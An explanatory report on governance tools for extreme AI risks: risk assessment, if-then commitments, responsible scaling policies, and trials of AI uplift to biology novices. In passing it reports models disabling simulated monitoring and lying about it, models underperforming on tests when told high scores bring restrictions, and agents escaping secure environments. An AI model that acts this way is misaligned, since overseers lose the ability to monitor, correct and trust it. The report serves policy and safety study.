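# Governance tools for extreme AI risks: risk assessment, if-then commitments and burden of proof

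## The extreme risks at issue and the governance tools proposed

Governance tools for extreme AI risks are rules and procedures to keep the most capable AI systems from causing harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The main ones are mandatory risk assessment, promises by companies to add specific protections once a model reaches a specific ability, laws that tighten automatically when models reach such abilities, a burden of proof on the developer, and special scrutiny for the most powerful models. Researchers developed many of these ideas in 2023. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues combined them in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), and companies and legislatures have been trying out versions of them since.

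### Frontier models

The systems in question are general-purpose models, programs that can write text, produce images, write software and operate a computer. Developers train a model by showing it enormous amounts of data and adjusting the strength of its internal connections until its outputs improve. Because they don't write its abilities in by hand, they find out what it can do largely by testing it afterwards. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

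Definitions of a frontier model differ. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The word "could" is deliberate, because several of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The definition excludes narrow programs, even very harmful ones. For example, it excludes a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues think such tools may call for more targeted law.

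Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, put more weight on novelty. They define frontier models as those that roughly match or surpass the best existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities, so that researchers understand them less well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no minimum size or computing power. It also covers agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human intervention.

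### Capability, risk and safeguard

The governance tools depend on distinguishing what a model can do from whether it is dangerous, which are easily confused. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that more than 100 experts helped to develop. A capability is what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions. A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A safeguard is a measure to protect against that harm.

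Suppose a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The risk depends on who can access the model, whether filters block the relevant questions, whether someone could steal it, and how hard it still is to get the materials and do the laboratory work. By filtering questions, protecting the model from theft, or delaying its release, a developer can therefore lower the risk without reducing the model's capability.

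A capability also needs something to set it in motion, either a person or a tendency in the model itself. As a cautious shortcut, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. A misaligned model tends to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. They defined extreme harm as something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. They also cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure is not an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is.

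### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person uses a capable model for a crime, a terrorist attack or a military operation. Some of this already happens on a smaller scale. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe criminal groups and state-linked attackers who use AI in their cyber operations, and a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The risk from biological weapons is less certain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but it is hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds novices back. Misuse is particularly difficult to prevent with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

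Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues described how this might happen even if developers mean well. The reward signal that developers use in training usually fails to capture everything they want, so a system may learn to satisfy the reward without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system may learn a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behavior elsewhere. In an example from the safety report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

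A highly capable AI system with the wrong goal could gain money, human trust and copies of itself on other servers as means to that goal, and each of these would make it harder to stop. People might also hand power to AI systems. Companies, governments and militaries that keep paying humans to check each decision may lose out to rivals that do not, once autonomous systems work faster and more cheaply than employees.

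There is less evidence for loss of control than for misuse. In February 2026 the safety report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, especially the ability to work independently for long periods, although the length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. By August, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In November, the World Internet Conference still described the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as insufficiently understood.

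### The paper and its reasons

The proposal was published twice, each time shortly before an international summit on AI safety. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, first appeared in October 2023 with 24 authors, before the summit at Bletchley Park in England. The *Science* version, with 25 authors, appeared on 20 May 2024, a day before the summit in Seoul. Its authors came from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere, and included Turing Award winners, legal scholars and the economics laureate Daniel Kahneman. The University of Oxford, in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), described it as the first time that such a large and international group of experts had agreed on policy priorities for advanced AI.

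The preprint already focused on frontier systems, included the if-then commitments, and proposed safety standards that depend on what a model can do. The 2024 *Science* version added the more demanding proposals: automatic triggers in law, the burden of proof and the safety case (a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough).

The preprint's description of AI is now out of date. In 2019 GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could not reliably count to ten. By 2023 its successors could write software, generate photorealistic scenes and advise on intellectual topics, but they had little ability to act on their own. As of late 2026, agents do valuable work in software and science (Benaich, 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026*), and some systems match or exceed human baselines on particular kinds of task.

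The authors' first reason for acting was the speed of AI progress. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power used to train a leading model grew about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). This estimate is rough because the efficiency figure comes from research on computer vision, not language models. Technology companies also had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and AI was already helping to write code and design chips for further AI.

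Fast progress is harder to plan for because developers often discover a model's abilities only after release. GPT-3, for instance, had existed for many months when researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step, without any retraining, improved its performance considerably. A regulator who had approved the model based on earlier tests would have underestimated what it could do.

Experts also disagree about timing. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans across many critical domains within the current decade or the next, though they said they did not know whether it would. The 2026 safety report still treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. Strict rules for everyone would be a needless burden if progress stalled, while loose rules could leave a country exposed if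 it continued. A conditional rule partly avoids this problem. People who expect no dangerous systems soon should also expect the rule to impose little burden, so they can accept it without agreeing that such systems are near.

Testing does not remove the uncertainty. A tester who gets a model to break into a computer system has shown that it can, but a model that fails the test may still succeed with another prompt, extra tools or further training. On dangerous capabilities, Bengio and colleagues concluded that evaluations "cannot reliably rule them out" and that any decision that depends on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin. The problem has since worsened. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to the safety report, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

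### How the tools fit together

The proposals answer five questions that a government faces when a company trains a new model: which models to watch, how to measure their risk, what must happen at a given level of danger, what the law does if no one makes a new decision, and which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

The authors wanted oversight to focus on the few most powerful systems, which at that time were the ones companies trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. They wanted to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy. Because a regulator has to identify the powerful models before anyone has tested them, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computing used in training. Governments also have to know what exists, so there were calls for registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and monitoring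 of supercomputer use.

Bengio and colleagues wanted risk assessment to be mandatory. They thought that the US executive order of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act should require more than company reports of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. They wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, and to be able to inspect its inner workings and train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary use does not. They acknowledged that assessing risk in society, as opposed to capability in a test, remained an open research problem.

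In an if-then commitment, a company states in advance the specific safety measures it will take if it finds specific red-line capabilities in its model. These commitments were proposed as a stopgap until regulation was ready, and were to be independently scrutinized. Regulators could then draw partly on the best company's commitments when setting standards for all companies.

Public triggers use the same conditional form but also bind companies that have made no commitments. Strict requirements take effect when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until adequate protections exist for exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could get around human control, governments should be ready to license their development, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, halt their development or release, and require security that could withstand state-backed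 hackers.

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Most products stay on sale unless someone shows that they are unsafe. For powerful frontier systems, the authors proposed the reverse. Developers would have to show that their plans keep risk within limits set by the government, and they would be liable if their safety claims later proved false. The authors reasoned that developers know their own systems best and that governments may not be able to build the expertise for reliable tests quickly. They also argued that people who disagree about the future of AI could accept the rule, because a weak system is easy to show safe.

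A hypothetical case shows how these tools depend on each other. A company in a country that has adopted all of them finishes a model large enough to fall under oversight. Auditors test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it answers well on some steps and poorly on others. A clear positive result would have triggered legal requirements, as well as the company's own commitment either to add filters and protection against theft or to delay release. With a mixed result, it is unclear whether either applies. Only the burden of proof still has force, and the company may not release the model until it can show that the risk is acceptable. The commitment and the legal trigger would both fail if the tests missed a capability.

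Most of these tools were already in use outside AI. The authors cited pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight reduces risk, and took the safety case from aviation, medical devices and defence software. They cautioned that AI differs from all of these in its potential to act and develop ideas autonomously, progress explosively and behave adversarially. Such oversight is also expensive. In its announcement, the University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and much of the food supply.

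The obvious objection is that acting too early could do harm. Anderljung and colleagues warned against both moving too slowly and overregulating in ways that stifle innovation. The 2026 safety report calls this problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues argued that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They offered no calculation for this, and a reader who thinks extreme harm is very unlikely has some reason to doubt it. Conditional rules only partly answer the objection, since a country has to pay for auditors and monitoring even if no trigger is ever met.

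The *Science* paper also leaves the hardest details open. It lists capabilities to look for, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. But it gives no test result that would count as reaching a milestone and no figure for acceptable risk, and it does not specify who would declare that a trigger had been met.

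## Risk assessment: from testing a model to estimating harm

Risk assessment is meant to supply the figures that the *Science* paper left open. It starts with what a model can do, estimates the harm that could follow, and ends with a decision on whether to accept that risk. The nuclear power and aviation industries have assessed risk this way for decades, and in 2023 researchers began adapting their methods to frontier AI. The steps are fairly standard, but the numbers they require are hard to estimate, and the work on biological weapons shows how serious this problem is.

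### The steps of an assessment

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test models for both dangerous capabilities and misalignment. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of a computer environment, earn money and run copies of itself. The test results would feed into a risk assessment, which would inform decisions about training, release and security.

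Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries, such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks.) Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that risk managers in other industries would find these techniques obvious and that AI would need more than them, but thought AGI companies should at least use them.

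Put together, the two approaches give a procedure with six steps:

1. Identify the hazards. A team can work forward, imagining how the next few years might go and looking for harms along the way, or it can start from a harm and keep asking how it might come about.
2. Write a threat scenario for each serious hazard, stating who does what and where the model helps. For a biological attack, the stages might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it.
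3. Test whether the model can help with those stages.
4. Estimate how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. Since there are few past AI disasters to count, the estimates come mostly from experts. In the Delphi technique, experts give forecasts anonymously, see how the others answered and revise over several rounds.
5. Subtract the effect of the safeguards. One aid is the "bow tie" diagram, which shows the causes and consequences of an accident together with the measures that should block each path. Whatever risk remains is the residual risk.
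6. Compare the residual risk with a limit. If it is too high, add safeguards and go through the steps again.

Developers would repeat this at several points in a model's life. Shevlane and colleagues wanted them to examine weaker models for warning signs before a large training run, test at regular intervals during the run, and release the model gradually. Testing would continue after release, because users find new applications and developers update their models. In a 2023 survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% of 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society agreed that AGI companies should assess risk before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should before training. A few jurisdictions have since begun to require parts of the procedure by law.

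### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose terrorists make 20 attempts a year to start an epidemic. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills a million people. The expected deaths are 20 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 a year. A company trains a model that would raise the chance of success to 0.5% if anyone could use it freely. Free access would therefore raise expected deaths to 100,000 a year, an increase of 80,000.

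The model had raised each attempt's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. The company adds safeguards that remove 90% of that increase, leaving 0.04 points, so each attempt now has a 0.14% chance of success. Expected deaths fall to 28,000. Since 20,000 of these would occur without the model, it still adds 8,000.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected deaths a year |
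|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| With the model, no safeguards | 0.5% | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| With the model and safeguards | 0.14% | 2.8% | 28,000 |

Expected deaths are an average that no actual year would match. Even with the model in use, about 97 years in 100 would pass without a successful attack, and a million or more people would die in each of the others. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst years may therefore want a stricter limit than one based on the average.

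The residual figure of 8,000 is the product of four estimates: the number of attempts, the added chance of success, the share of that added chance that remains after safeguards, and the deaths per success. A tenfold error in any one of them makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. The residual rises to 80,000 if there are 200 attempts instead of 20, if the model adds 4 percentage points instead of 0.4, if a success kills ten million people, or if the safeguards do not work at all. If two of the estimates are ten times too low, it rises to 800,000.

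Smaller mistakes about safeguards matter too. A filter that removes 80% of the added success instead of 90% lets through twice as much, which doubles the residual to 16,000.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company can set thresholds for a model's capabilities or for the harm it might cause. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as at most 10,000 expected additional deaths a year. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds, but no company seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

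Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies had set their capability thresholds without a proper foundation. Companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave little attention to how likely that was. How dangerous a capability is depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared society is. A threshold that ignores this may be needlessly strict if other barriers would prevent the harm. Thresholds for different dangers may also correspond to very different levels of risk, so a company may spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one. A company that has not set a risk limit in advance can always decide, once its new model is ready, that the risk is acceptable.

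Testing what a model can do is much more reliable than estimating how many people it will harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

In the worked example, this means running the calculation backwards from the limit of 10,000 added deaths, with the same 20 attempts and one million deaths per success. Without safeguards, a model may add at most 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. With safeguards that stop 90% of the added success, it may add up to 0.5 points before they are applied. The company then asks experts which test results correspond to these two figures. The first result is the capability threshold at which the company must have the safeguards in place, and the second is the point beyond which those safeguards are no longer enough.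 The invented model adds 0.4 points, so the company may release it only with the safeguards.

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to do so, and regulators can draw on some precedents from other industries. US aviation rules require that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

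But the precedents vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues found range from a one in a million chance per year to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. AI may also bring benefits that no other industry can match, which would be a reason to accept more risk, but nobody has a good way to weigh scientific advances against deaths.

The choice of baseline can also change the estimate. For a danger that already exists, such as biological attack, it usually makes sense to count only the marginal risk, the part the new model adds. But a company could measure this against a world without AI or against one in which its rivals' models are already available. If every company takes its rivals' models as given, each can find that its own model adds little, while the total risk keeps rising. The period the estimate covers matters too. Twelve months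 would suit a company's planning, but building a biological weapon may take several years, so the estimate would leave out much of the harm.

### Asking experts for the numbers

A developer cannot look up the number of attempts or the chance that each succeeds. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes the usual workaround. Modelers break the path to harm into steps small enough to measure, and experts estimate how a given score on an AI test would change the chance of success at each step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert estimates of this kind for power plants. Dividing up the path can also show where help from AI would matter most. For instance, one step in a cyberattack might be so hard without AI that it limits the whole attack, and evaluators could build a test for that step.

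SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has developed one of the fuller versions. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), this version combines Delphi panels, language models acting as experts, and Monte Carlo simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, each input is a range, and a computer repeatedly picks a value from each range and calculates the result. In the worked example, the output would be a spread of possible death tolls instead of the single figure of 8,000, so a decision-maker could see how often the result exceeds the limit.

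These models have better evidence behind them for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. A panel on cyber risk can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software vulnerabilities. There is no comparable record of biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have not happened. A panel on biological risk also needs experts in weapons and biodefense, and people who can judge what a test score means in practice.

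Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) called expert panels slow and expensive, and noted that few experts understand both AI development and a particular danger. Many wanted to know whether language models could stand in for the experts, but others worried that nobody had shown this to work. A 2024 study cited in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since simulated experts' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias.

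*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the broadest survey of human judgment on biological risk, covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The higher estimate depends heavily on whether a model that scores well on such a test would help someone in a laboratory.

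### Trials with novices

Researchers can measure that help directly. They give one group of people an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is the "uplift" from AI. Early trials were small or took place on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants. It also lists a 2024 trial in which OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild effect, which was not statistically significant.

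A much larger laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone in a laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

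Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

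Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group succeeded in growing cells more often (69% against 55%) and about six days sooner, and it had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

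When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it is evidence against a very large effect. The fivefold increase in the chance of success assumed in the worked example looks too high for novices using mid-2025 models, at least in the laboratory part of the work.

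Results for tasks done on a computer are quite different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

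One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that a chatbot cannot easily put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which gives this explanation some support. But a later reanalysis suggests that tacit knowledge was only part of the problem.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. But the notebooks showed that many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that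 could work, and 12 of them succeeded. So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, and some of the failures probably came from bad advice. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

Mak also co-wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. The trial's results fit this argument only in part. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which should depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only about one in 15 novices without AI completed all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials to hand.

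A trial result also has to change someone's estimate of the risk before it can affect a decision. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested how much this trial changed such estimates. They asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

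After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a hypothetical repeat in which AI raised success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, would roughly double their estimate. They evidently thought a novice would need much besides laboratory skill to cause an epidemic.

### Why the evidence stays ambiguous

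Developers can no longer argue, as they could for some years, that a model is safe because it does worse than experts on biology tests. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, a researcher who co-authored the laboratory trial noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose researchers also worked on the computer-based trial and the reanalysis, later tested an unreleased model that beat every expert in its comparison.

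A very high score doesn't establish that the risk is high, either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the same virology test as a measure of knowledge. The test doesn't show whether a model would agree to help, or whether its help would improve anyone's work in the lab. Harder questions are still somewhat informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

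Trials answer a more useful question than quick tests do, but they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 laboratory trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. According to METR's post, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A leading biology test costs a comparable amount, so the harder constraint is finding people who can run such trials. The post proposes running one about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the quick tests correctly. This would suit models that a company keeps on its own servers, where it can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows more risk than expected. It would help much less with models that people have already downloaded.

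Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution and later rewrote its safety policy, partly because of this ambiguity.

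Low scores have also become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2026 safety report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so can hide an ability. High scores are less affected, since a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

### Are the numbers worth having?

With inputs this uncertain, an estimate such as 8,000 expected deaths can look falsely precise, an objection that Koessler and colleagues took seriously. There are few past incidents to learn from, and estimates are generally weakest for rare and extreme events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can choose convenient assumptions at each step and end up with a low number that looks scientific.

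The forecasts of biological risk support the objection. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, the middle half of their estimates for the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Supporters of explicit estimates reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it never writes that level down. An explicit estimate lets other people see the assumptions and dispute them one at a time. Koessler and colleagues suggested making the estimates harder to manipulate by having a different outside assessor handle each stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the overall estimate. They also wanted the estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests,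 instead of automatically blocking a release.

Estimates can also improve with evidence. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed widely about how often novices would succeed without AI. The trial measured that rate, which gives later estimates a starting point. In the follow-up survey, the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk fell within a narrower range, though some of the narrowing may be conformity, because they had also seen one another's answers.

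The reply is convincing for only some uses of the numbers. An estimate can show which input matters most, or whether a safeguard is worth its cost, even if the total is far off. It is much weaker as evidence that a model stays under a limit. In the worked example, the company's residual risk of 8,000 deaths is below the limit of 10,000, but the true figure would exceed the limit if it were more than 25% higher than the estimate. If the estimate were 40 deaths, it could be too low by a factor of 200 and the true figure would still be under the limit.

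## If-then commitments: how they began and how one is built

With an if-then commitment, a developer decides in advance which model abilities its current safeguards could not handle, instead of estimating the harm from each finished model. Someone still has to judge how dangerous each ability is, but they can do so before a finished model and its expected revenue are at stake.

### The first proposal and the first policy

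The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became the independent nonprofit METR that December. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy that any developer could adopt. The developer would state which test results would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models, which protections it relied on, and how it would catch warning signs early. It would also explain how it would respond if its protections fell behind its models' abilities, and how outsiders could check whether it was keeping its commitments.

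One of METR's examples was a model that could acquire money, copy itself to new computers and adapt to obstacles. Criminals could use it as an unusually flexible computer worm, and people might find it impractical to shut down. To handle such a model safely, a developer would need very good protection for its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, because thieves might steal them or the model might copy them out itself. For a model that could cause human extinction or automate AI research, adequate protections might be many years away, and METR suggested a developer could commit to an indefinite pause. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and did not intend them to replace regulation.

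Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general description, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic's policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 and similar models at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet reliable enough to add much risk. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it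 substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined.

Each level had two sets of safeguards. A developer needed containment measures, mainly security against theft, before it trained or stored a model, since a stolen model is dangerous even if the developer never releases it. The developer needed deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

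Anthropic set a specific test threshold for autonomous replication. A model would meet it by passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads across poorly secured computers. One success in ten attempts counted as passing a task, because Anthropic expected that a model that succeeded 10% of the time could easily be improved. Anthropic had no such threshold for biological weapons and was still developing those tests with outside experts.

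Anthropic also compared the risk from a model with the risk from search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of this baseline so that it could not point to its rivals to make its own marginal risk look small.

### One commitment, taken apart

The clearest account of how a single commitment works came a year later from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, worked through one example in detail. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

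The example begins with a threat scenario. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them want to. According to one estimate given to the US Congress, about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, photographs and video. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser.

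The next step is to turn the scenario into a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggested a chance of more than 10%, for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise.

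These figures make the threshold much easier to interpret, but Karnofsky did not derive them from a limit on harm. Twenty attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of killing a million people, would mean two million expected deaths a year, about 200 times the limit in the worked example of risk assessment. The comparison is loose because many real attackers would be less capable than Karnofsky's, and his catastrophes could kill far fewer than a million people. Still, a threshold that sounds strict can allow a great deal of risk just below it.

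Next comes a way to tell whether a model is near the threshold. Ideally, researchers would ask determined novices to make and release a weapon, half of them with the model's help, and count the successes. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky described some substitutes:

- Novices attempt equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless germ, as they later did in the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues.
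- Novices do similar work while a human expert advises them over chat, playing the part of a future AI. This shows where advice helps most, and researchers can turn the conversations into quick tests for real models.
- The model answers questions about biology and chemistry. This was the usual method in 2024 because it is fast and cheap.

The question sets can give early reassurance but little more, as the later biology tests showed. A model may score well only because it memorized similar problems from its training data, and a low score doesn't rule out the ability. Karnofsky therefore thought a developer should act when tests suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

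### How large a margin the tests need

Developers test models only at intervals, so a model can cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during a training run. It also called for a test every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so if a new method achieves the same result with half the arithmetic, a model trained with it counts as having twice the compute.

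A fourfold increase in compute can take up most of a training run. In a 100-day run with the same chips and methods throughout, for instance, cumulative compute quadruples between day 25 and day 100.

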